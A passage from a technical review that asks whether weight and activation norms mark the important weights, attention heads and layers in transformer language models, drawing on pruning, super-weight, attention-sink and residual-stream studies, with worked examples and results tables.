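Researchers who prune individual weights met the problem of missing information decades ago. Yann LeCun and colleagues proposed Optimal Brain Damage in 1989. It starts from a trained network, where the slope of the loss with respect to each weight is close to zero, so that the effect of removing a weight depends mainly on how sharply the loss curves. For a weight $w_q$, the estimated increase in the loss is

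$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} H_{qq}\, w_q^2,$$

where $H_{qq}$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. Ranking weights by magnitude gives the same order only if the curvature is the same for all of them. The formula is also unaffected by the tenfold rescaling. A weight that grows by a factor of 10 has its curvature divided by 100, and the product stays the same.

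Optimal Brain Surgeon, from 1993, takes interactions between weights into account. Suppose a neuron has two inputs that are almost always equal, with weights 3 and 2. Removing the weight of 2 does considerable harm if nothing else changes, but hardly any if the other weight rises to 5. Optimal Brain Surgeon calculates the damage after the best such adjustment,

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}},$$

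where $H$ is the matrix of all second derivatives. Inverting that matrix is impossible for a network with billions of weights. SparseGPT, a method from 2023, therefore applies the idea to one layer at a time and tries to preserve the layer's output instead of the final loss.

Magnitude pruning ignores curvature and removes the weights with the smallest $|w_q|$. It worked well on smaller networks, where researchers usually retrained the network after pruning. Retraining lets the remaining weights compensate for those removed, so the ranking only has to leave a good starting point for retraining, even if it predicts the immediate damage poorly.

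Retraining a language model with billions of parameters is expensive, so the choice of weights matters more there. Wanda, the method of Sun and colleagues, scores the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ by

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j\|_2,$$

where $\|X_j\|_2$ is the norm of input $j$. The reasoning is simple. If a neuron computes $0.5x_1 + 2x_2$, with $x_1$ typically 8 and $x_2$ typically 1, the first term contributes 4 and the second 2. Magnitude pruning would remove the weight of 0.5, although doing so changes the output twice as much as removing the weight of 2. Wanda's score is what Optimal Brain Damage gives (up to squaring) when the aim is to preserve each neuron's output.

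Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B without retraining and measured its perplexity on encyclopedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. It rose from 5.68 to 17.29 with magnitude pruning, 7.26 with Wanda and 7.22 with SparseGPT. The results of magnitude pruning varied widely between models. Its perplexity was 20.21 on LLaMA-13B but only 6.37 on LLaMA-2-13B, where Wanda's was 5.56.

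Much of the difference comes from which weights are ranked against each other. Magnitude pruning of LLaMA-7B gave a perplexity of 17.29 when all the weights in a layer's matrix were ranked together, but 8.86 when Sun and colleagues ranked only weights that act on the same input against each other. Magnitude was therefore a fairly good guide among weights that shared an input. Wanda gives exactly the same result in this setting, because the input norm scales all the weights being compared equally and doesn't change their ranking.

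Adjusting the remaining weights after pruning can partly make up for a poor choice of which weights to remove. Updating them to restore each layer's output reduced the perplexity after magnitude pruning from about 17.6 to 12.6 but did not improve Wanda's result. Fully retraining the remaining weights of the Wanda-pruned model reduced its perplexity from 7.26 to 5.98, close to that of the original model.

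Pruning by magnitude alone can also work without retraining, up to a point. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Jaiswal and colleagues, which found that magnitude pruning could remove 30 to 50% of the weights in pretrained transformers before performance collapsed. Within that range, it did as well as methods that need far more computation. This is consistent with the idea that very small weights are mostly dispensable, but it provides little evidence about how the larger weights rank in importance.

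### Ranking whole heads by their weights

Choi, Son and colleagues (2025) tested weight magnitude directly as a measure of head importance in *Entropy Meets Importance*. They pruned heads from BERT models trained for eight language-understanding tasks and compared several ways of choosing which to remove. One removed the heads with the smallest L2 weight norm first. Others chose heads at random, by the gradient score of Michel and colleagues, or by attention entropy, removing the heads with the most concentrated attention first. The study's own method combines the gradient score with attention entropy and protects heads with concentrated attention. The table gives the average score over the eight tasks; the intact models scored 86.80.

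| Heads removed | Random | Smallest weight norm | Lowest gradient score | Most concentrated attention | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.67 | 72.36 | 86.42 | 86.01 | 86.50 |
| 30% | 79.59 | 66.88 | 84.47 | 73.64 | 85.20 |
| 50% | 69.82 | 63.24 | 79.50 | 66.44 | 81.43 |

At every pruning level, removing the heads with the smallest weights hurt performance more than removing heads at random. With 10% of heads removed, performance fell by about one point under random removal and by more than 14 under removal by weight norm. If norms were uninformative, the two methods should have done about equally well, so the heads with small weights must have been unusually important, at least as a group.

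The damage was concentrated in the six of eight tasks that require the model to compare two texts. With 10% of heads removed, scores on these tasks were 6 to 29 points lower with the norm ranking than with random removal. On one of them, judging whether a passage answers a question, accuracy was 60.81% with the norm ranking and 89.87% with random removal. The difference was less than two points on the other two tasks, which involve classifying a single sentence's sentiment and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Some heads with small weights may well carry information between the two texts being compared.

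The result may also reflect differences between layers more than differences between individual heads. BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so removing 10% means removing about 14. If one layer has smaller norms than the others, a single ranking over the whole network could remove nearly all of its heads, whereas random removal spreads the loss across layers. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) found that the norms of QK and OV products vary from layer to layer in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads only within each layer would show whether this explains the result in BERT. It would also be a fairer comparison, since all heads in a layer receive the same input.

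The result is therefore strong evidence against using one norm ranking for all of BERT's heads, and weaker evidence about norms within a layer. Even across the whole network, removing half the heads by norm beat removing them at random on two of the eight tasks, although its average was lower.

### One weight against seven thousand

For single weights, size can be a poor guide to importance. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found one weight in Llama-7B whose removal left the model unable to produce coherent text. Removing the 7,000 other largest weights, some of them larger than that one, did less damage.

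| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Perplexity on encyclopedia text |
|---|---|---|
| intact | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| super weight removed | 35.14% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other largest weights removed | 69.22% | 6.08 |

The super weight is in an early feed-forward layer, in the matrix that writes back to the residual stream. Its input is also unusually large, and multiplying the two produces an enormous activation that persists through almost the whole network. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored this activation, average accuracy recovered to about 50%, so the activation explains only part of the effect. Without the super weight, the model assigned much more probability to common words and punctuation. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

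Super weights show the same effect as Wanda's two-input example, on a larger scale. A large weight has an ordinary effect when its input is ordinary, but it can dominate the layer's output when its input is very large. Yu and colleagues locate super weights by looking for spikes in a layer's inputs and outputs, which takes a single run on one prompt. They found between one and six per model.

Subramanian and colleagues repeated the removal in five models, using positions found this way, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-1B, setting two weights to zero raised perplexity from 13 to nearly 48,000. The same nine positions produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 text samples they ran through the model, so the effect doesn't depend on a particular text. The apparent damage depends on the measure. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose more than four-thousandfold, but accuracy on multiple-choice science questions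 fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%.

In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues chose weights by magnitude instead. Zeroing the two largest weights in the corresponding matrices had practically no effect on any of the models. The largest weights in one of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, were bigger than those in OLMo-1B (1.20 against 0.83). Llama-3-8B collapsed when they zeroed weights at positions found from activation spikes, whereas its close relative Llama-3.1-8B was practically unaffected when they zeroed the largest weights. The comparison shows that magnitude fails to find super weights, but it doesn't establish Subramanian and colleagues' conclusion that the super-weight phenomenon isn't universal, because they changed the search method along with the models.

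*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) later extended the finding to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative feed-forward networks. It applied the spike search to several such models, and removing the weights the search found made all of them produce repetitive, uninformative text. All these super weights are in feed-forward layers, so they don't show directly that weight norms misjudge attention heads.

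### Norms as a guide to which heads work together

Researchers also use weights to find out which heads pass information to each other. In the circuit for completing "John", for instance, some heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name "Mary". Elhage and colleagues proposed detecting such connections with what is now called the Composition Score. If $M_1$ is the OV product of an earlier head and $M_2$ is the QK or OV product of a later one, the score is

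$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{\|M_1 M_2\|_F}{\|M_1\|_F\,\|M_2\|_F}.$$

The composition score between two heads is large when the later head reads strongly from the directions the earlier head writes to most. Dividing by the norms of the two matrices removes the effect of their overall size, but their relative size in different directions still affects the score.

Yamagiwa and colleagues compared this score with the Projection Kernel, which discards size altogether. For each head, they take the subspace to which its output matrix can write, and the subspaces from which its query, key and value matrices can read. If $U$ and $U'$ are sets of perpendicular unit vectors spanning two such subspaces, one vector per column, the kernel is

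$$\mathrm{PK} = \|U^{\top}U'\|_F^2.$$

When two subspaces share some directions and are otherwise perpendicular, this score is the number of dimensions they share. In GPT-2 small, it ranges from 0 to 64, and two random subspaces would score about 5.3 on average. Inserting an invertible matrix between a head's value and output matrices doesn't change the score, because the subspaces stay the same.

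The matrix $M$ from the earlier example shows how far the two scores can differ. Suppose an earlier head writes to two dimensions of the stream with strengths 10 and 0.1, and a later head reads from the same two dimensions. If the later head reads with the same strengths, the Composition Score is almost exactly 1. If it reads with strengths 0.1 and 10, the score is about 0.014. The Projection Kernel is 2 in both cases, the maximum for two dimensions.

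Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head in GPT-2 small, once by the Composition Score and once by the Projection Kernel. They then checked how well the top of each ranking picked out 36 heads with known roles, mostly in the "John" circuit. They measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and would be around 0.25 for a random one, since a quarter of the heads count as correct. The Composition Score averaged 0.265 and the Projection Kernel 0.395. The kernel also did better in two other small models, with 0.268 against 0.141 in BLOOM-560M and 0.251 against 0.190 in Qwen2-0.5B.

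Over all pairs in GPT-2 small, the two scores agree well, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% of either ranking, the correlations are between −0.25 and 0.19. Selecting pairs because one score is high lowers the correlation by itself, so the scores disagree less than these figures suggest. But researchers usually examine only the top of a ranking, where the choice of score makes a large difference.

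Discarding size did not always give the best score. For connections from one head's output to another's values, the kernel scored 0.289, while two other similarity measures that retain relative magnitudes scored 0.409 and 0.428. The labels also come mainly from a single task, so finding real connections that aren't labeled doesn't improve a measure's score.

A head that is closely connected to other heads isn't necessarily important. Using the Projection Kernel, Yamagiwa and colleagues identified one head in the fifth layer of GPT-2 small as a hub that shares directions with many earlier and later heads. This head attends mostly to the token at its own position and passes on what it reads there. The residual stream already carries information forward at each position, and they leave open what the head adds.

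## Do larger activations mark the more important heads?

Unlike a weight norm, the length of a head's output depends on the inputs the head receives. This length, measured after the output matrix, also stays the same when the head's matrices are rescaled in ways that cancel out. Researchers first used output norms to correct a different measure, the attention weight.

### High attention, small contribution

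A common way to study a head is to look at which tokens receive its attention, on the assumption that a token with more attention contributes more to the head's output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, pointed out that the attention weight is only one of two factors. A head's output at position $i$ is

$$h_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O,$$

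where $b_V$ is a bias that some models add to the values. They therefore measure the contribution of token $j$ by the norm $\|a_{ij} f(x_j)\|$. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to a comma whose transformed vector $f(x)$ has length 0.1, and 10% to "John", whose transformed vector has length 5. The comma contributes a vector of length 0.09 and "John" one of length 0.5, more than five times as long.

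Kobayashi and colleagues applied this measure to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier studies had found that many heads attend heavily to the separator token, which marks the end of a passage, although changing these attention weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. Separators contributed little when measured by norms, which could explain this. Across BERT's heads, the attention to a separator and the length of its transformed vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so separators that received more attention tended to have shorter vectors. The correlation was weaker for commas and full stops (−0.25) and almost absent for ordinary words (−0.06).

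The norms also carried information that the attention weights lacked. Rarer words had longer transformed vectors (rank correlation 0.75), but rarity had practically no correlation with attention (0.06). In a German-to-English translation model, the norms matched words to their translations more accurately than the attention weights did.

These results compare the tokens that one head attends to. Comparing whole heads requires the norm of the sum $h_i$, because contributions from different tokens can cancel. If a head divides its attention equally between two tokens with transformed vectors $(3, 0)$ and $(-3, 0)$, each contributes a vector of length 1.5, but the head's output is zero.

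### Why attention sinks have short value vectors

BERT's separator is an attention sink, a token that receives much attention although it carries little relevant content. In most recent language models, the main sink is the first token of the text. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai et al., 2024) reports that a sink usually has much smaller value vectors than other tokens but a much larger residual-stream norm. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token has by far the largest residual-stream norm from the second layer almost to the last. The largest vectors in the residual stream therefore belong to a token from which heads copy almost nothing.

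Attention sinks are useful because the softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so a head with nothing relevant to copy still has to attend somewhere. If it attends to a token whose value vector is close to zero, it adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

Guo and colleagues reproduced this in a transformer with one layer and one head. They trained it on sequences of characters in which the next character usually depended only on the current one. After any of three trigger characters, though, the next character was a copy of the one before the trigger. The trained head attended to the preceding character at triggers and to the start of the sequence everywhere else. Removing the head made predictions after triggers worse than random guessing but didn't affect the other predictions, which the feed-forward layer handled.

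Their analysis of a simplified version shows how the attention and the short value vector reinforce each other during training. Let $\alpha$ be the score that the head assigns to the first token at positions where it isn't needed. As $\alpha$ grows, the unwanted contribution from other tokens shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\alpha}$. The pressure on $\alpha$ to grow further shrinks like $e^{-2\alpha}$, which gives

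$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \propto e^{-2\alpha}, \qquad \alpha(t) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\log t.$$

The score keeps growing, but more and more slowly. Meanwhile, the heavy attention to the first token makes any content in its value vector harmful, so training removes that content. The remaining part adds the same number to every logit, which doesn't change the predictions. Because the model uses 64 characters, this part is about an eighth as long as the original vector. When Guo and colleagues replaced the softmax with a function that lets all attention scores go to zero, the model still learned the task, but no sink formed and the value vector didn't shrink.

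OLMo-7B, a language model whose developers published its weights at many stages of training, changed in a similar way. In one late layer, the first token and the full stop came to receive more than 90% of the attention on average, and their value vectors shrank until they were much smaller than those of other tokens.

### Removing the heads with the smallest outputs

If a head attends to a sink with a short value vector, its output is short, and removing it should do little harm. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on a large scale in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, and their results are the best evidence in favour of norms. They compared 12 scores for finding inactive heads. Two use attention weights (the average attention to the first token, and how concentrated the attention is). Two use the norms of value vectors, either the first token's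 or the average over all tokens. Two use the norm of the head's output, either at the last token or averaged over all tokens. The other six are these same scores, each divided by its average over the heads in the layer.

The scores picked out different heads. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the thresholds so that each score marked about 10% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B. For any two scores, the overlap was at most 58% of the heads that either one marked.

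They then ran 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families on MMLU, a test with 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They recomputed the scores for each question and set the outputs of all heads beyond the threshold to zero, so a head could be removed for one question and kept for the next. They varied the threshold to find the largest share of heads they could remove using each score while keeping accuracy within 1% of the intact model's. The table compares attention to the first token, which earlier work had used to identify inactive heads, with the best of the other scores for each model.

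| Model | Heads removed by attention to first token | Heads removed by best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.7% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

A head's average output norm, divided by the average for its layer, was the best of the 12 scores in 8 of the 14 models and among the top three in 13. Attention to the first token was the best score in only a few models. It did particularly badly in the OLMo 2 family, whose heads often use another token as a second sink. A small output norm identifies an inactive head whichever tokens it attends to. On two other tests, the models could lose even more heads, averaging 21.4% for physical common sense and 14.5% for pronoun resolution.

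The norm was also more consistent across tests. To mark 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.46, 0.44 or 0.47 times the layer's average output norm, depending on the test. The corresponding thresholds for attention to the first token ranged from 0.08 to 0.27.

Under these thresholds, a "small" output need not be close to zero. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct could lose 19.5% of its heads on MMLU, so the removable heads included some whose outputs were nearly half as long as the layer's average. Their norms alone don't imply that the model could lose so many of these heads at once without a noticeable drop in accuracy.

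The 12.2% is slightly optimistic because the best score for each model was chosen on the same questions used to calculate that figure. The tests were also all multiple choice, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues warn that in longer generated text, wrongly removing one head could spoil everything that follows. Their best score requires each head's output, so using it to find inactive heads doesn't avoid computing them.

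The larger gap is that they removed only heads from the low end of each ranking, at most about 30% of the total. There is a simple reason why norms should work there. Removing a set of heads changes the stream at that point by at most the sum of the lengths of their outputs:

$$\Big\|\sum_k h_k\Big\| \le \sum_k \|h_k\|.$$

If all these outputs are short compared with the residual stream, removing them barely changes the next block's input. But removing a long output doesn't necessarily have a large effect. The experiment therefore supports using norms to find heads that a model can do without on a given input, but it doesn't test whether the heads with the longest outputs matter most.

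### Before or after the output matrix

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measure the norm of a head's output, the weighted average of its value vectors, before it is multiplied by the output matrix. They chose this point because the output matrix maps all heads into one shared space, where their contributions may cancel. They add that setting a head's output to zero has the same effect before or after the output matrix.

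Neither reason is conclusive. Measuring each head separately, before or after the matrix, doesn't detect cancellation between heads. Removing a given head has the same effect under both definitions, but the definition determines which heads fall below the threshold.

The norm before the output matrix also depends on the arbitrary scaling of the value matrix. Suppose four heads in a layer each have a norm of 1. Multiplying the first head's value matrix by 10 and dividing its output matrix by 10 leaves the model's computation unchanged, but it raises that head's norm to 10 and the layer's average to 3.25. The relative score of each of the other three heads then falls from 1 to 0.31, so with a threshold of 0.46, all three count as inactive.

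Weight decay probably prevents such extreme cases in trained models, because it tends to balance the value and output matrices. But even when the matrices are balanced, activation norms measured before the output matrix understate the differences between heads. If one head's OV product is four times as large as another's and the two are otherwise alike, its value matrix is only twice as large, so its activation norm at that point is also only twice as large.

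Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated the MMLU test on three models with the norm taken after the output matrix. The average share of removable heads changed little, from 8.6% to 8.3%. In individual models it changed from 11.0% to 9.9%, from 7.3% to 6.0%, and from 7.5% to 9.0%. The norm after the output matrix is still the safer choice for ranking heads, because it measures what each head adds to the residual stream.

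### Heads that are dormant on some texts

Scoring the heads separately for each question matters because a head that is inactive on one kind of text can be important on another. Guo and colleagues found such a head in layer 16 (counting from 0) of Llama 2-7B. On Wikipedia text, it attends almost entirely to a sink, and setting its output to zero hardly changes the loss. On GitHub code, it attends to other tokens, and removing it raises the loss considerably. They call the head dormant on Wikipedia text and active on code, and report that many other heads switch in similar ways under conditions that are harder to describe.

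An average norm over mixed text can hide this pattern. If a head's output has length 0.1 on prose and 5 on code, and 10% of the text is code, the average is 0.59. A head whose output has length 0.59 on every input gets the same score, but removing it may have different effects. The 12% of heads that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could remove are therefore not a fixed set that the model never needs.

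Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, looked for a fixed list of heads. They scored each head by its average attention to the first token, then removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing a high-scoring head hardly changed accuracy on MMLU, while removing a low-scoring one had more variable effects, including some clear losses.

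In the deeper layers, scores were high and removing a head had close to zero effect on average. In the early layers of Gemma and Qwen, scores were low but removing a head also had little effect, so a low score there didn't mean that the head was needed. Llama's early layers had some high scores, but removing heads there sometimes reduced accuracy. Attention to the first token is therefore a fairly reliable sign of redundancy only in the deeper layers.

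Sok and colleagues then permanently removed the heads with the highest scores, except those in the first and last layers. They compared this sink-aware pruning with two methods that remove whole components, one based on weight magnitude and the other on Wanda's combination of weights and input norms. The table gives average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests, with perplexity on encyclopedia text in brackets.

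| Model | Share removed | Intact | Weight magnitude | Wanda | Attention to first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 64.8% (10.2) | 54.3% (18.0) | 59.4% (13.5) | 64.1% (11.3) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 71.6% (10.2) | 54.6% (25.6) | 57.3% (24.6) | 69.4% (13.6) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 67.3% (7.7) | 40.3% (315.2) | 57.2% (10.8) | 63.1% (20.6) |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 64.9% (17.3) | 50.2% (30.9) | 61.8% (18.5) | 64.3% (19.9) |

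Sink-aware pruning preserved accuracy best in all four models, but Wanda gave lower perplexity in Llama and Qwen. Which method better identified the less important components therefore depends on whether importance is measured by accuracy or perplexity. Multiple-choice tests can also understate the damage from pruning. Qwen3-4B kept nearly all of its average accuracy after sink-aware pruning, but its score on school mathematics, where it has to write out a solution, fell from 86.1% to 31.7%. It scored 18.8% after pruning with Wanda and 1.7% after pruning by weight magnitude.

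These results don't contradict those of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, who found attention to the first token a worse measure than output norms, because Sok and colleagues didn't include the output norm in their comparison. Their baselines use weight magnitude, or weights combined with input norms, and neither directly measures the length of the vector a head adds to the residual stream.

### What a long output can hide

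One reason why a long output may matter little is that it hardly changes from one input to the next. With $\mu$ for a head's average output, the average squared norm splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h\|^2 = \|\mu\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \mu\|^2.$$

Suppose a head writes $(6, 0.5)$ on half of the inputs and $(6, -0.5)$ on the other half. Its squared norm is 36.25, of which only 0.25 comes from the part that varies. Mean ablation would remove only that part. The norm of $h - \mu$, the head's output minus its mean, would better indicate how much information the head passes on.

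An output may also be large mainly in directions that later components barely use. The normalisation before each block multiplies every dimension of the stream by a learned scale, and some of these scales are small. For example, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, found that the outputs of feed-forward blocks in BERT and GPT-2 had extreme values in a few dimensions, which the next normalisation tended to shrink. In the layers where the feed-forward block had a relatively large effect, the correlation between a dimension's typical size and its scale ranged from −0.45 to −0.78 in BERT and from −0.22 to −0.59 in GPT-2.

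These few dimensions accounted for most of the change the blocks appeared to make. Kobayashi and colleagues used norms to measure how much a block changed the relative contributions of the input tokens, with 0 meaning no change. Ignoring the 1% of dimensions with the smallest learned scales reduced the average change from 0.21 to 0.09 in BERT and from 0.15 to 0.02 in GPT-2. The experiment tested feed-forward blocks, but attention heads add their outputs to the same stream, and those outputs pass through the same kind of normalisation. A norm that includes the learned scale would avoid this particular error.

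### When outputs cancel

Two long outputs can also cancel. Suppose three heads in one layer write $(6, 0)$, $(-6, 0)$ and $(0, 0.5)$ to an otherwise empty two-dimensional stream, and later components read only the second coordinate. The sum is $(0, 0.5)$. Normalisation without mean subtraction rescales it to length $\sqrt{2}$, so the second coordinate becomes 1.41. The table shows the effect of setting different heads to zero.

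| Heads removed | Stream | Second coordinate after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| none | $(0, 0.5)$ | 1.41 |
| first | $(-6, 0.5)$ | 0.12 |
| second | $(6, 0.5)$ | 0.12 |
| first and second | $(0, 0.5)$ | 1.41 |
| third | $(0, 0)$ | 0 |

The first two heads are equally important by norm, and the third is negligible. The third head's output is 0.12 times the layer's average length, far below the thresholds that marked 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct. Removing any one of the three heads nearly or completely eliminates the second coordinate, which suggests that all three are important. But removing the first two together has no effect, which suggests that only the third matters.

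Single and joint removal give different results because of the normalisation. Neither of the first two heads writes to the second coordinate, but when only one of them is removed, the other's output makes the stream twelve times as long, and the normalisation then shrinks the useful part. Without normalisation, the second coordinate would remain 0.5 whenever the third head was present.

The third head also shows that a short output isn't always safe to remove. The example has an extreme imbalance between the directions that heads write to and those that later components read. Results from Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that most heads with short outputs in real models are not like the third head, at least on the tests they used.

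### Heads that erase earlier outputs

In trained models, one head's output can also cancel that of a head in another layer. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that transformers might need some components to clear information from the residual stream, which they called memory management, because the heads and neurons that write to the stream greatly outnumber its dimensions. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a case of this in GELU-4L, a language model with four layers of eight heads each and a 512-dimensional residual stream.

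To follow one head's output $b$ through the network, they calculated how much of it remained in the stream $a$ at each later point:

$$\mathrm{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|b\|^2}.$$

The ratio is 1 if the stream still contains the head's whole output and 0 if the stream no longer has any component in that output's direction. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed close to 1 through the second layer and dropped to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of those eight heads consistently wrote in the direction opposite to the first-layer head's output, and together they removed about 91% of it in the median case.

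The six heads were responding to the first head's output. When Janiak and colleagues subtracted that output from the vectors the six heads use to compute their values, the heads largely stopped writing in the opposite direction, and the ratio after the third layer's attention was 0.91.

The first head's norm measures its whole output, although erasure leaves little of that output past the middle of the network. The norms of the six erasing heads measure vectors that partly serve to remove it. The first head can still be important, since components in the second layer can use its output before it is erased.

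The same head can also appear to influence predictions that it has nothing to do with. Janiak and colleagues wrote a prompt about something in a cupboard, "either on the top or on the", which the model continued with "bottom". The first-layer head's direct contribution to the logits favoured "bottom" over "top". But this contribution hardly changed when they replaced the head's input with each of 300 unrelated texts, so the preference had nothing to do with the cupboard. The erasing heads cancelled much of this kind of contribution. Three other prompts gave the same result. Janiak and colleagues also tested four other heads, chosen for their large direct contributions to the answers across the four prompts, and those contributions changed greatly.

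Ablation gives different results depending on whether cancelling heads respond to each other. Suppose the second head in the three-head example is in a later layer and writes $(-6, 0)$ only because it reads $(6, 0)$ from the stream. Removing the first head now removes both vectors, and the second coordinate stays at 1.41. Removing the second head still reduces it to 0.12. The first head now appears unimportant and the second essential, although their outputs are equally long and the intact model's stream is the same as before. Janiak and colleagues documented this kind of response in only one head of one small model, so it's unclear how many heads in larger models respond this way.

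## Do norms pick out the important layers?

All heads in a layer add their outputs to the residual stream at the same point, so the lengths of those outputs can be compared directly. Lengths can't be compared this way across layers, because the stream's norm grows as it passes through the network. Two layers that write equally long vectors may change the stream by very different proportions.

### How fast the residual stream grows

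Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured the norm of the residual stream in GPT2-XL, a 48-layer version of GPT-2. Between layers 5 and 41, the norm grew by about 4.5% per layer, or nearly fivefold in total. Most of the other models they tested also had long stretches of exponential growth, but the norm sometimes shrank in a few models from the research group EleutherAI. The norm at the first token followed a different, irregular curve.

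In GPT2-XL, the norms of the attention and MLP outputs grew across layers at roughly the same rate as the norm of the residual stream. Ranking layers by raw output norm would therefore favour late layers, even though their outputs are not larger relative to the stream.

Suppose one layer adds a vector of length 10 to a stream of length 100, and another adds a vector of length 2 to a stream of length 5, both at right angles to the stream. The first vector turns the stream by about 6 degrees and the second by about 22. Since normalisation removes differences in length, the shorter vector has the larger effect on the next block.

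Heimersheim and Turner considered two explanations for the growth. Later layers might have weights that produce longer outputs from any input, or the stream might hold more separate pieces of information in later layers, which can lengthen a layer's output even when its input has a fixed length. Their tests mostly support the first explanation. The norms of the OV products grew at about the same rate as those of the attention outputs. When the MLPs were given random vectors of fixed length, their output norms also grew exponentially from layer 30 to layer 43.

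But the norms of the MLP weight matrices did not grow at this rate. Instead, the share of active neurons rose from layer 5 to about layer 20, which no single matrix norm captures. Random vectors are also an imperfect test, because they activated about four times as many neurons as real inputs.

It is less certain why a model would learn to do this. Heimersheim and Turner guess that normalisation makes old information hard to cancel exactly, so outweighing it with longer vectors is easier. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a similar numerical argument. If 100 layers each add an independent vector of length 1, the stream has length about 10, so layer 101 has to write a vector of about that length to overwrite it.

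### When two coordinates make up most of the length

A few coordinates can account for almost all of the residual stream's norm. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports activations up to 100,000 times larger than others in the same model. In LLaMA2-7B, these massive activations occur in two fixed dimensions of the stream, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. Their values hardly change from text to text. They act as constant offsets that draw attention to those tokens, making them attention sinks.

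For example, suppose a stream vector has 4,096 entries, of which two have size 1,000 and the rest have size 1. Its length is about 1,416, but would be only 64 without the two large entries. If a layer replaced all the ordinary entries with unrelated values of the same size, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors would still be 0.998. We can therefore learn very little about changes to the ordinary entries from the vector's length or direction.

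In this case, a huge norm indicates something the model needs. Sun, Chen and colleagues describe massive activations as indispensable, and removing the super weight that creates one in Llama-7B left the model incoherent. But the norm is a poor guide to what else the layer does. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced the activations to one feed-forward layer in each model. Whether that layer produces them for a given token depends on a single number in its input.

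### Measuring a layer's output against the stream

Two measures take the stream's length into account. With $x_\ell$ for the stream entering layer $\ell$, they are

$$R_\ell = \mathbb{E}\,\frac{\|x_{\ell+1} - x_\ell\|}{\|x_\ell\|}, \qquad \mathrm{BI}_\ell = 1 - \mathbb{E}\,\frac{x_\ell \cdot x_{\ell+1}}{\|x_\ell\|\,\|x_{\ell+1}\|},$$

where the averages run over texts and token positions. $R$ is the relative update, the length of what the layer adds divided by the length of the stream. The other measure is Block Influence, which Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, introduced to choose layers for deletion. It is one minus the average cosine similarity between a layer's input and output. In the earlier example, the relative updates are 0.1 and 0.4, and the Block Influence scores are about 0.005 and 0.07.

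If a layer doubles the length of the residual stream without changing its direction, the layer's relative update is 1 but its Block Influence is 0. The score of 0 is correct for the next block, whose normalised input stays the same, but the doubling halves the size of later layers' outputs relative to the stream.

Both measures treat all directions as equally important, but a small shift in the right direction can decide the next token. After normalisation, a stream vector with 4,096 dimensions has a length of 64. A layer with a relative update of only 0.02 shifts it by about 1.28. If the unembedding vectors of "John" and "Mary" differ by a vector of length 2, and the shift points along that vector, the difference between their logits changes by 2.56. This can raise the probability of "John" from 22% to 78% if these are the only two candidates. The layer's Block Influence would be only 0.0002.

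High similarity between a layer's input and output also results partly from the architecture. Most current language models normalise only the input of each block, which is called pre-norm. Men and colleagues show that in an untrained pre-norm network, each block's output has roughly constant length, while the length of the residual stream grows with the square root of the number of layers. Deep layers therefore have low Block Influence even before training.

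Scores for single layers can also overstate importance. If one layer adds a long vector and the next removes it, both layers score high even though together they change little. Patrawala and colleagues found partial cancellation of this kind in many recent models.

### What happens when researchers delete layers

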